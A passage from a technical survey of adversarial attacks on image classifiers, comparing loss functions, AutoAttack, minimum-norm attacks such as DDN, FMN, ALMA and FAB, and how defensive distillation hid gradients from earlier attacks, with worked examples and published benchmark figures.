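|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
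| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Logit ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered the accuracy by about four to five and a half points, compared with one or two points for replacing PGD with Auto-PGD. As in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the loss mattered more than the solver. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a step size in advance, since the best fixed step varied from one network to another.

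### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Suppose the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have logits of 8 and 5. The cross-entropy is 0.13 and has a useful gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the true class's lead from 2 to 200, and the gradient then rounds to zero in single precision. The same rounding can break the L-BFGS attack. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it never moves.

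Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues only from 81.3% on unmodified images to 79.7%. A targeted attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.2%. Croce and Hein also showed that dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy made PGD much more effective.

Their difference of logits ratio loss, or DLR, builds this correction in:

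> DLR = −(Z of y − best other Z) / (highest Z − third-highest Z)

In the example it equals −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, whether or not the logits are multiplied by 100. It becomes positive once the model misclassifies the input. The formula needs at least three classes.

On individual networks, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. DLR's denominator changes the direction of the search, favouring images on which the runner-up is close to the top class and the third class is far behind. The scale of the logits is probably not the main reason for the gap, because multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the sign of the margin loss's gradient, and Auto-PGD only checks whether one loss is higher than another.

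The targeted version of DLR compares the true class with a chosen target t and replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without this change, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class. Croce and Hein run it against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Outside MNIST, it reduced accuracy further than the untargeted version did on 35 of 36 networks, sometimes by more than 12 points. The targeted attack had the advantage of nine runs to the untargeted attack's five, but four extra runs probably don't explain the largest gaps.

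### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with two other attacks and counts an image as broken if any part finds an error within the radius.

| Part | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Untargeted, within the radius | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Nine target classes, within the radius | 900 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Smallest perturbation for each of nine targets | 900 steps |
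| Square Attack | Random changes, with no gradients | 5,000 forward passes |

Running all four parts of AutoAttack in full takes at least 8,800 queries per image. *NERO-Net* (2026) describes the same four parts and notes that RobustBench, a benchmark that tracks progress in robustness, uses AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. These results limit a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They based it on running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, which gave very similar final losses. But all those runs used cross-entropy, so they could not show whether another loss would find more errors. The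 conjecture held up much better on Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by only 3 points, than on many other networks.

Square Attack, the gradient-free part, matters when gradients are unreliable. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier's output discontinuous, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.3%. Targeted Auto-PGD reduced it to 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and all four parts together to 18.5%.

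### When "CW" means a loss

Many papers report accuracy under a "CW attack" that is really PGD with the Carlini–Wagner margin loss. This version uses a fixed radius, with no distance term and no search over c. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) calls it PGDCW and presents it alongside ordinary PGD, from which it differs only in the loss.

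Mądry and colleagues helped to establish the shorter name by writing only "CW" in their results tables, although their text explains that they minimise Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD. On MNIST with 40 steps, cross-entropy left 93.2% accuracy and the margin loss left 94.0%. On CIFAR-10, 20 steps with cross-entropy left 45.8%, while 30 steps with the margin loss left 46.8%. A reader who saw only the tables might conclude that PGD had beaten the Carlini–Wagner attack, but Mądry and colleagues did not run that attack. Their figures compare only the two losses, and cross-entropy was slightly better on the two networks tested. In Croce and Hein's averages the margin loss does better, partly because they include networks on which cross-entropy fails badly.

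Mądry and colleagues also tried a confidence of κ = 50 on MNIST, which left accuracy at 93.9%. Within a fixed radius, κ only determines whether the attack continues after the model misclassifies the input, so it should have almost no effect on the number of errors.

The settings usually show which attack a paper ran.

| Reported detail | Carlini–Wagner attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
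| Radius ε | None | Stated, often 8/255 |
| Penalty weight c | Starting value or number of search steps | None |
| Step setting | Learning rate for Adam | Step size α |
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| Usual result | Mean or median distance | Accuracy at ε |

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reports "Carlini-Wagner (CW)" results from 20 steps with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the same settings it uses for PGD. The attack is therefore almost certainly PGD with the margin loss, which *MemLoss* (2025) more clearly calls "PGD with CW loss". *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports the number of search steps over the constant and a mean ℓ2 distance for the original attack.

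The last row of the table is the least reliable clue, because an evaluator can compute an accuracy from the original attack's distances by counting the images whose distance exceeds ε. If the settings are missing, the only way to be sure is to check the code.

A "CW-20" result adds limited evidence to a PGD-20 result at the same radius. Both use the same algorithm and step size, so a poor step size would weaken both. Running both still helps detect saturated cross-entropy.

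### Searching for the smallest radius

Any fixed-radius attack becomes a minimum-norm attack if the evaluator repeats it at different radii. Carlini and Wagner did this for the gradient sign attacks they compared with their own. Cinà and colleagues use a more explicit procedure, with ten runs per image:

1. Run the attack at a starting radius.
2. Halve the radius after a success, or double it after a failure, until there is both a radius that succeeds and one that fails.
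3. Spend the remaining runs on bisection, each time trying the midpoint between the largest failure and the smallest success.

In the one-dimensional example, where the true class leads by 2 − 5δ, an attack that solves each problem perfectly succeeds whenever ε is at least 0.4. The search from a radius of 1 goes as follows.

| Run | Radius | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Succeeds | 0 to 1 |
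| 2 | 0.5 | Succeeds | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Fails | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | Fails | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4375 | Succeeds | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.4063 | Succeeds | 0.375 to 0.4063 |
| 7 | 0.3906 | Fails | 0.3906 to 0.4063 |
| 8 | 0.3984 | Fails | 0.3984 to 0.4063 |
| 9 | 0.4023 | Succeeds | 0.3984 to 0.4023 |
| 10 | 0.4004 | Succeeds | 0.3984 to 0.4004 |

The result, 0.4004, is only 0.1% too large, but a badly chosen starting radius would make it less precise. Cinà and colleagues start at 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. On a robust MNIST network, an image might have a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. Doubling from 1/255 takes eight runs to pass that distance, which leaves two for bisection and a final interval 0.06 wide. Starting at 0.2 or 0.3 would be much better for that network.

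Bisection also assumes that a failure rules out every smaller radius. If the run at 0.5 failed by mistake, the search would never test a radius below 0.5 and would end at about 0.502, a quarter too far, with no sign of a problem in the output. Repeating the attack from a new random start at the largest failed radius checks for this with little extra compute. Saving the smallest successful perturbation across all steps and runs also matters here, since an attack may pass through a closer misclassified input before it reaches the full radius.

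The search must divide its query budget among its runs. With 2,000 queries, an attack at one radius can take 1,000 steps, but each of ten runs can take only 100. In the example, three of the ten runs are used to find a rough interval. The attack may still weaken much less than the tenfold cut in steps suggests. In *MemLoss*, one network's accuracy under PGD was 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD suits short runs because it sets its checkpoints according to the number of steps available.

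Restarts are harder to fit within a query budget. Five restarts of 100 steps use 1,000 queries at any radius where they all fail, so a budget of 2,000 covers only two such radii. Cinà and colleagues found this problem in one library's version of Auto-PGD, which used five random starts by default and ran out of queries before it could try smaller radii.

Batching also needs care, because each image soon needs its own radius. Of the libraries Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib accepted a separate radius for each image in a fixed-radius attack. Evaluators using the others must group images by radius or attack them one at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) avoids the repeated runs with a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts each image's radius as it runs.

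### Choosing between a radius and a distance

A fixed-radius attack is better when the radius is already set, as it is on a leaderboard or in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples for every batch. The attack uses all its queries to search for an error within that radius and can stop as soon as it finds one.

Fixed-radius attacks also suit classifiers with random components, whose output can change from one pass to the next. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on such classifiers because it returns images very close to the boundary, where a small change in the output can restore the correct label. An attack that keeps raising the loss past the boundary is more likely to produce errors that persist across passes.

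Measuring a distance for every image makes more sense when there is no agreed radius. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* instead runs PGD on MNIST at every radius from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. This takes 40 runs at non-zero radii, while bisection over the same range could find each image's distance to within 0.01 in six runs.

A single radius can also give a misleading ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A has a smallest adversarial distance of 0.4 on each of five images, and classifier B has distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. At a radius of 0.3, A gets all five right and B gets three. At 0.5, A gets none right and B still gets three.

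## Minimum-norm attacks that avoid the search over the penalty weight

The Carlini–Wagner attack restarts for every penalty weight c it tries, and a projected gradient attack restarts for every radius. An evaluator cannot find a good c once and reuse it, because the best value varies from image to image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best c for the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than ordinary ones.

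Later attacks adjust a radius (DDN, FMN and APGDmin) or a penalty weight (ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD) during a single run.

### DDN: a radius that moves at every step

Rony and colleagues named their attack Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN. It measures Euclidean distance, and each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, scale it to length α, and add it to the perturbation.
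2. If the current image is adversarial, multiply the radius ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

The radius starts at 1 and γ is 0.05. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Whether the radius grows or shrinks depends only on the label, so the attack needs no penalty weight to balance the norm against the loss.

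In the one-dimensional example, where the true class leads by 2 − 5δ, rescaling puts δ exactly at the radius each time.

| Step | Radius | True class's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | −3.25 | Succeeds |
| 2 | 0.9975 | −2.99 | Succeeds |
| 3 | 0.9476 | −2.74 | Succeeds |
| 19 | 0.4171 | −0.09 | Succeeds |
| 20 | 0.3962 | 0.02 | Fails |
| 21 | 0.4160 | −0.08 | Succeeds |
| 22 | 0.3952 | 0.02 | Fails |

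The radius then alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One decrease and one increase multiply it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is 0.25% smaller than the one before. The attack reaches 0.4007 at step 51 and 0.4002 at step 92.

With two pixels, the attack also has to find the direction. Suppose the true class leads by 2 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ and the current perturbation is (0.5, 0), which just reaches the boundary. The closest point on the boundary is (0.32, 0.24), at a distance of 0.4. Shrinking the perturbation by 5% to (0.475, 0) would restore the correct label. DDN first adds a gradient step of length α = 0.1, which gives (0.58, 0.06), and then rescales the result to length 0.475, which gives (0.472, 0.049). The classifier still mislabels the image because the change of direction makes up for the shorter length.

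Rony and colleagues chose γ so that 100 consecutive successes would shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, or one and a half levels of a single pixel value. An evaluator who changes the number of steps or the starting radius should reconsider γ. With their value, growing the radius from 1 to 5 takes 33 steps.

For their comparison, they ported the Carlini–Wagner attack to another software library and ran it with 9 values of c and up to 10,000 steps each, stopping a run early when it no longer improved. The table gives untargeted results for 1,000 images per dataset.

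| Dataset | Attack | Gradients per image | Median ℓ2 distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 1.41 | 857 s |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 1.45 | 1.5 s |
| MNIST | DDN | 1,000 | 1.43 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 36,009 | 0.145 | 1,793 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 0.133 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 0.398 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 0.323 | 10 minutes |
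| ImageNet | DDN | 1,000 | 0.319 | 99 minutes |

DDN always succeeded except in the 100-step ImageNet run, where its success rate was 99.6%. Its distances were measured on images rounded to 256 levels at every step. When Rony and colleagues limited Carlini–Wagner to 100 steps in total and tuned its settings for each dataset, DDN with 100 steps still found shorter perturbations on all three datasets.

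Results for targeted attacks were less one-sided, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini–Wagner's mean distance over all targets was 0.280, slightly better than DDN's 0.287 after 1,000 steps. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the median distance for untargeted attacks was 1.90 with DDN and 2.11 with Carlini–Wagner. Taking the shortest result for each image from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered the median to 1.83, so DDN had not found the closest adversarial example for every image.

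### FMN and APGDmin: estimating the distance to the boundary

DDN only works well for Euclidean distance. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extends the moving radius to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. DDN stretches any perturbation shorter than the radius, which makes it hard to explore sparse perturbations. FMN projects only perturbations longer than the radius. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

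FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the margin loss L, the true class's lead in logits. Until its first success, it sets the radius from an estimate of the distance to the boundary:

> ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q

The norm in the denominator depends on the distance being measured. It is the Euclidean length of the gradient for ℓ2, the sum of the absolute values of its entries for ℓ∞, and the largest of those absolute values for ℓ1. If the lead is 0.26 and the gradient is (2, −0.5, 0.1), the estimated distance is 0.26/2.6 = 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.26/2 = 0.13 for ℓ1.

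In the 2 − 5δ example, FMN's first estimate is 2/5 = 0.4, which DDN needs 19 steps to approach. But FMN's formula counts a tie as a failure, so on an exactly linear classifier the radius would stay at 0.4 and the attack would never succeed. A slight overshoot would fix this. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite radius so that the radius doesn't limit the first steps.

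After the first success, FMN shrinks the radius by a fraction γ when the current image is adversarial and grows it by γ when it is not. When shrinking the radius, it also caps it at the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. DDN keeps γ at 5%, but FMN reduces it to 0.01% by the end of the run, so its oscillation around the boundary gets smaller. FMN can also start from an image of another class, in which case it first runs a binary search along the line between that image and the original.

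Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with Carlini–Wagner and DDN on 1,000 test images per dataset. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the smallest perturbation. The table gives median untargeted ℓ2 distances after 1,000 forward passes per run.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
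| MNIST, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, trained on ℓ2 attacks | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks with extra data | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On a fourth MNIST network, which was provably robust on some images, Carlini–Wagner failed on so many images that its perturbations had no finite median norm. DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN on this network, with a median norm of 0.79 against 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may have hindered FMN's first steps.

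The set-up put Carlini–Wagner at a disadvantage. Pintor and colleagues gave it 9 values of c with up to 250 steps each, but 1,000 forward passes cover only four full runs. The figures fairly represent what the attack achieves within 1,000 forward passes, but not what it achieves when its search over c finishes.

A step takes about the same time in both attacks. On the first CIFAR-10 network, Carlini–Wagner took 25.9 milliseconds per step and FMN took 24.9. FMN saved time by taking fewer steps. It came within 10% of its final distance after 28 steps, compared with 67 for Carlini–Wagner. On the ordinary MNIST network, FMN took 16 steps and Carlini–Wagner took 110. This measure uses each attack's own final distance, so an attack that converges quickly to a poor result also scores well.

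FMN even did slightly better than PGD at a fixed radius. With 1,000 steps each and an ℓ2 radius of 0.15, FMN fooled an ImageNet network on 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for PGD.

APGDmin, introduced in *Adversarial Frontiers*, adds a moving radius to Auto-PGD. It sets the first radius using the same kind of estimate as FMN. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the norm of the shortest successful perturbation, and after a failure it expands the radius. Auto-PGD's step size is tied to its radius, so APGDmin rescales the step whenever the radius changes. If the radius falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a step of 0.2 becomes 0.16. After halving the step at a checkpoint, APGDmin returns to its closest adversarial example, because the image with the highest loss may now lie well outside the radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* does not directly compare APGDmin with Carlini–Wagner, which is not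 in its pool of attacks.

### ALMA: learning the penalty weight

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALMA, which keeps a penalty on the loss but adjusts its weight at every step. At the closest adversarial example, any small move that reduces the distance also restores the correct label, and the slopes of the distance and the weighted loss cancel at one particular weight, called the Lagrange multiplier μ. ALMA estimates μ instead of searching for it. In the 2 − 5δ example, δ² has a slope of 0.8 at the boundary and the lead has a slope of −5, so μ = 0.8/5 = 0.16, which is also the smallest c that works with the Carlini–Wagner loss f6.

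Let h be the loss, positive while the classifier is correct and negative once it is wrong. ALMA minimises the distance plus a penalty P:

> P(h) = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0
>
> P(h) = μh / (1 − ρh) if h < 0

The parameter ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. The new multiplier is the slope of P at the current h:

> μ + 2μρh + ρ²h²/2 if h ≥ 0
>
> μ / (1 − ρh)² if h < 0

A failed attempt raises μ and a success lowers it, and the size of the change depends on how far the image is from the boundary. ALMA averages the new value with the old one because μ would otherwise fluctuate too much.

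A simplified version of the example shows why. In it, ρ = 1, h is the logit lead, and after every update the attack finds the exact minimum of δ² + μ(2 − 5δ), which is at δ = 2.5μ. The averaged version sets μ to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the newly computed one.

| Update | μ, averaged | δ | μ, not averaged | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.47 | 0.089 | 0.22 (fails) |
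| 2 | 0.180 | 0.45 | 0.642 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.43 | 0.013 | 0.03 (fails) |
| 10 | 0.160 | 0.401 | | |

With averaging, μ settles at 0.16 and δ at 0.4, but without it each update overshoots by more than the last. In a real run, ALMA takes a single gradient step between updates instead of solving for δ, so δ and μ converge together. Rony and colleagues saw similar spikes in μ when they attacked an MNIST image without averaging. The final distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 when they kept 90% of the old μ at each update.

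The ALMA paper recommends keeping 50% for runs of 100 steps and 90% for runs of 1,000 or more. ALMA uses the DLR loss with its sign reversed as h. If the attack has not yet succeeded and h has fallen by less than 5% over ten steps, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2. It sets the learning rate so that the first step covers a chosen distance, 0.1 for ℓ2, and starts lowering the rate only after the first success.

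The table gives their median ℓ2 distances. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows are geometric means over three networks each.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | ALMA, 100 steps | ALMA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| MNIST, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 3.32 | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
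| CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Rony and colleagues counted passes through the network instead of measuring run time, which also depends on hardware and software. On CIFAR-10, ALMA used 200 or 2,000 passes per image, while Carlini–Wagner used about 16,000 or 156,000. On ImageNet, a targeted Auto-PGD attack with a search over the radius did slightly better than ALMA, with a median perturbation of 0.34, but used about 12,000 passes.

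Their MNIST summary lists a 40% success rate for Carlini–Wagner, but this is a geometric mean over four networks. The attack succeeded almost every time on the three networks in the table and on only 2.6% of images for the fourth, which was trained for provable robustness. On that fourth network, ALMA with 1,000 steps always succeeded, with a median of 1.26. DDN had a lower median, 0.97, but failed on 0.7% of images.

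ALMA also accepts distances other than norms if they have usable gradients. Rony and colleagues tested a measure of colour difference and LPIPS, which compares the internal features that a network computes for two images. On CIFAR-10, a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to LPIPS found a smaller median distance than ALMA (0.0047 against 0.0060), but ALMA was clearly better on ImageNet (0.0113 against 0.0207). Rony and colleagues nevertheless write that the Carlini–Wagner attack matched or beat ALMA on both datasets.

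### PDGD and PDPGD: adjusting the weight from the label

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, stay closest to the Carlini–Wagner objective. Their primal-dual gradient descent attack, PDGD, minimises

> λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · log(1 + eᵐ), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

where m is the true class's lead in logits. The ratio λ₂/λ₁ does the job of c. Matyasko and Chau describe the attack as a game in which one player changes the perturbation to lower this objective and the other changes the weights to enforce the wrong label. The second player looks only at the label, so the size of the loss has no direct effect on the weights.

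The paper's printed objective for the second player reverses the label condition, so it would raise λ₂ after the attack succeeds. The text correctly describes raising λ₂ while the classifier is still right and reducing it once the classifier is wrong.

The updates are multiplicative, with an initial rate of 0.1. If each failure multiplies λ₂/λ₁ by e^0.1, or about 1.1, then 23 consecutive failures raise it tenfold. The Carlini–Wagner code takes a complete run, of up to 10,000 steps, to raise c by the same factor. In practice the weight moves somewhat more slowly, because the attack smooths it and lowers the rate during the run.

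PDGD needs a gradient for the distance, which ℓ0 does not provide. The proximal version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a shrinkage step for the distance. EAD does the same for ℓ1, and PDPGD extends the approach to the other norms. The table shows the result of applying each shrinkage step to the perturbation (0.25, −0.04, −0.30), with a strength of 0.1 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and a cut-off of 0.1 for ℓ0.

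| Norm | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | (0.25, 0, −0.30) | Removes small changes and keeps large ones intact |
| ℓ1 | (0.15, 0, −0.20) | Moves every change towards zero by the same amount |
| ℓ2 | (0.19, −0.03, −0.22) | Shortens the whole perturbation |
| ℓ∞ | (0.225, −0.04, −0.225) | Trims the largest changes to a common level |

The ℓ∞ step lowers all the largest changes together, which stops the largest change from alternating between pixels as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt.

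Matyasko and Chau ran Carlini–Wagner with 9 values of c and 10,000 steps for each value. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, they used 1,000 steps instead. They chose the best of three learning rates for their own attack but list only one for Carlini–Wagner. Their attack took 500 steps from each random start, plus 500 more to refine the best result. The table gives the time for 1,000 images and the average accuracy under ℓ2 attack over three networks and five radii. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

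| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner accuracy | Primal-dual accuracy | Carlini–Wagner time | Primal-dual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 starts | 48.1% | 33.9% | 3,758 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10 starts | 37.5% | 36.1% | 15,230 s | 1,157 s |
| Restricted ImageNet, 1 start | 42.3% | 32.1% | 36,451 s | 5,127 s |

Most of the MNIST gap comes from the network trained with ℓ∞ attacks, where the mean distance was 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.11 for the primal-dual attack. On the ordinary network, the means were 1.01 and 0.98. Matyasko and Chau report only means, not medians.

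### How well the new papers ran Carlini–Wagner

In all four comparisons, the researchers who proposed the new attack also set up the Carlini–Wagner runs. Cinà and colleagues warn that such comparisons use different settings and numbers of passes through the model, which can unfairly favour one attack.

The ImageNet results give a specific reason for doubt. DeepFool stops at the first error it finds, so an attack that spends thousands of steps shortening its perturbation should not end up with a longer one. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, their attack's perturbations were about a third as long as DeepFool's. In the DDN paper, however, DeepFool's mean distance was shorter, 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of images. On Matyasko and Chau's ordinary Restricted ImageNet network, DeepFool's mean was 0.54 and Carlini–Wagner's was 0.75.

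Running the attack for longer may not help, since ten times as many steps left the ImageNet median in the ALMA paper at 0.57. The learning rate is a more likely cause. At a rate of 0.01, Adam's first step moves a mid-grey pixel by about 0.005. Over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, that gives a Euclidean length of about 2.6, several times the distance the attack is meant to find. On MNIST the same step has a length of at most 0.14. None of the four papers tests this explanation, but an evaluator running Carlini–Wagner on large images should try lower learning rates.

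The evidence for savings in computation is much stronger than the evidence for differences in distance. On the ordinary MNIST network, where Carlini–Wagner seems to have worked well, DDN came within 3% of Carlini–Wagner's median distance with about 1/540 as many gradient computations. The large gaps on MNIST networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks are harder to interpret. In the ALMA paper, ten times as many steps cut Carlini–Wagner's median on one such network from 3.32 to 2.28, so the attack may still have been improving when it stopped.

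### FAB, the trust-region attack and σ-zero

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) develops DeepFool into the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which has neither a penalty weight nor a step size. Like DeepFool, FAB estimates the nearest boundary from a linear approximation of the network. It then projects both the current image and the original onto that boundary, respecting the pixel range, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, usually slightly past the boundary. Including the original's projection keeps the attack from drifting away from the original image, which DeepFool does not prevent. After each success, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues. In the two-pixel example, it would go back from (0.5, 0) to (0.45, 0) and then, without the overshoot, to (0.467, 0.044), cutting the perturbation's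 length from 0.5 to 0.469. Multiplying the logits by a constant does not change FAB's result. FAB needs a lot of computation because finding the nearest boundary takes a gradient for every class. In the ALMA paper's count, 100 iterations on ten classes took 1,201 queries, six times as many as 100 steps of DDN. For ImageNet, FAB has a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time.

The trust-region attack of Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), described in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, also uses a moving radius, but the radius limits each step rather than the whole perturbation. At each step, the attack predicts how much the true class's lead over another class will fall and compares this with the actual fall. It allows a longer next step if the actual fall is more than 90% of the prediction and requires a shorter one if it is less than 50%. The attack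 stops at the first misclassification and does not try to shorten the perturbation afterwards. In the paper's own ℓ2 tests on four CIFAR-10 networks, its average perturbations were as long as Carlini–Wagner's on one network and 1% to 9% longer on the others. On ImageNet networks it was up to 37 times faster than Carlini–Wagner, and on ResNet-50 it took 1.02 seconds compared with 27.04.

For ℓ0, *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient. A function such as δ²/(δ² + 0.001) maps a change of 0.4 to about 0.99 and a change of 0.001 to about 0.001, with a slope in between. The attack also uses a projection that removes small changes, and it adjusts the strength of that projection during the run to balance sparsity against the loss. It therefore needs neither the search over c nor the pixel-by-pixel freezing used in the Carlini–Wagner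 ℓ0 attack. In the paper's own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ-zero beat competing sparse attacks on success rate, perturbation size and efficiency without lengthy tuning.

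## Checking whether an attack has found the smallest perturbation

When an attack finds no adversarial example, or only a distant one, the classifier may be robust or the attack may have failed. Researchers have often mistaken a failed attack for a robust classifier, as they did with defensive distillation.

### How defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks

Defensive distillation trains two networks with the same architecture. During training, both divide their logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The first network learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. When the second network classifies new images, T is set to 1.

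*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reports that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy on unmodified images. Both reductions were measured with only one attack, the saliency-map attack JSMA, which could change at most 112 input values.

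The paper gives two other measurements as signs of robustness. On MNIST, the share of pixels an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But the attack stopped at a limit of 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the second figure probably reflects that limit more than the location of the class boundary. Gradients also shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which turned out to be why attacks were failing.

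Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the temperature, T. A network trained with T = 100 must produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence, and it keeps those logits when T returns to 1. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. With logits that large, the softmax usually gives one class a probability of 1 and rounds the others to zero. The gradients then round to zero too, even though larger logits alone do not move the class boundaries.

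L-BFGS stopped without making progress because its gradients were zero. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner ran it with their margin loss, which uses the logits directly. They note that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also fix the problem.

Rounding does not explain every failure. A version of JSMA that uses logits had usable gradients but treated all logits as equally important. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes. The fast gradient sign method still failed after division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

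The table gives mean Euclidean distances for their own ℓ2 attack, which succeeded on every image.

| Dataset | Target | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | Random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the distances roughly doubled. The CIFAR-10 network was still very easy to fool, because a distance of 0.36 spread evenly over an image changes each value by less than two levels out of 255.

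The effect of temperature is clearer evidence that the defence only disabled attacks. In the original MNIST tests, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, but the mean distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

### Tiny gradients and lost gradients

A gradient can be close to zero because the network is nearly certain of the true class, or because the computer has rounded a usable gradient to zero. The table shows the size of each loss's slope with respect to the true class's lead in logits, for a two-class network.

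| True class's lead | Cross-entropy for the true class | Cross-entropy for the target | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.00 | 1 |

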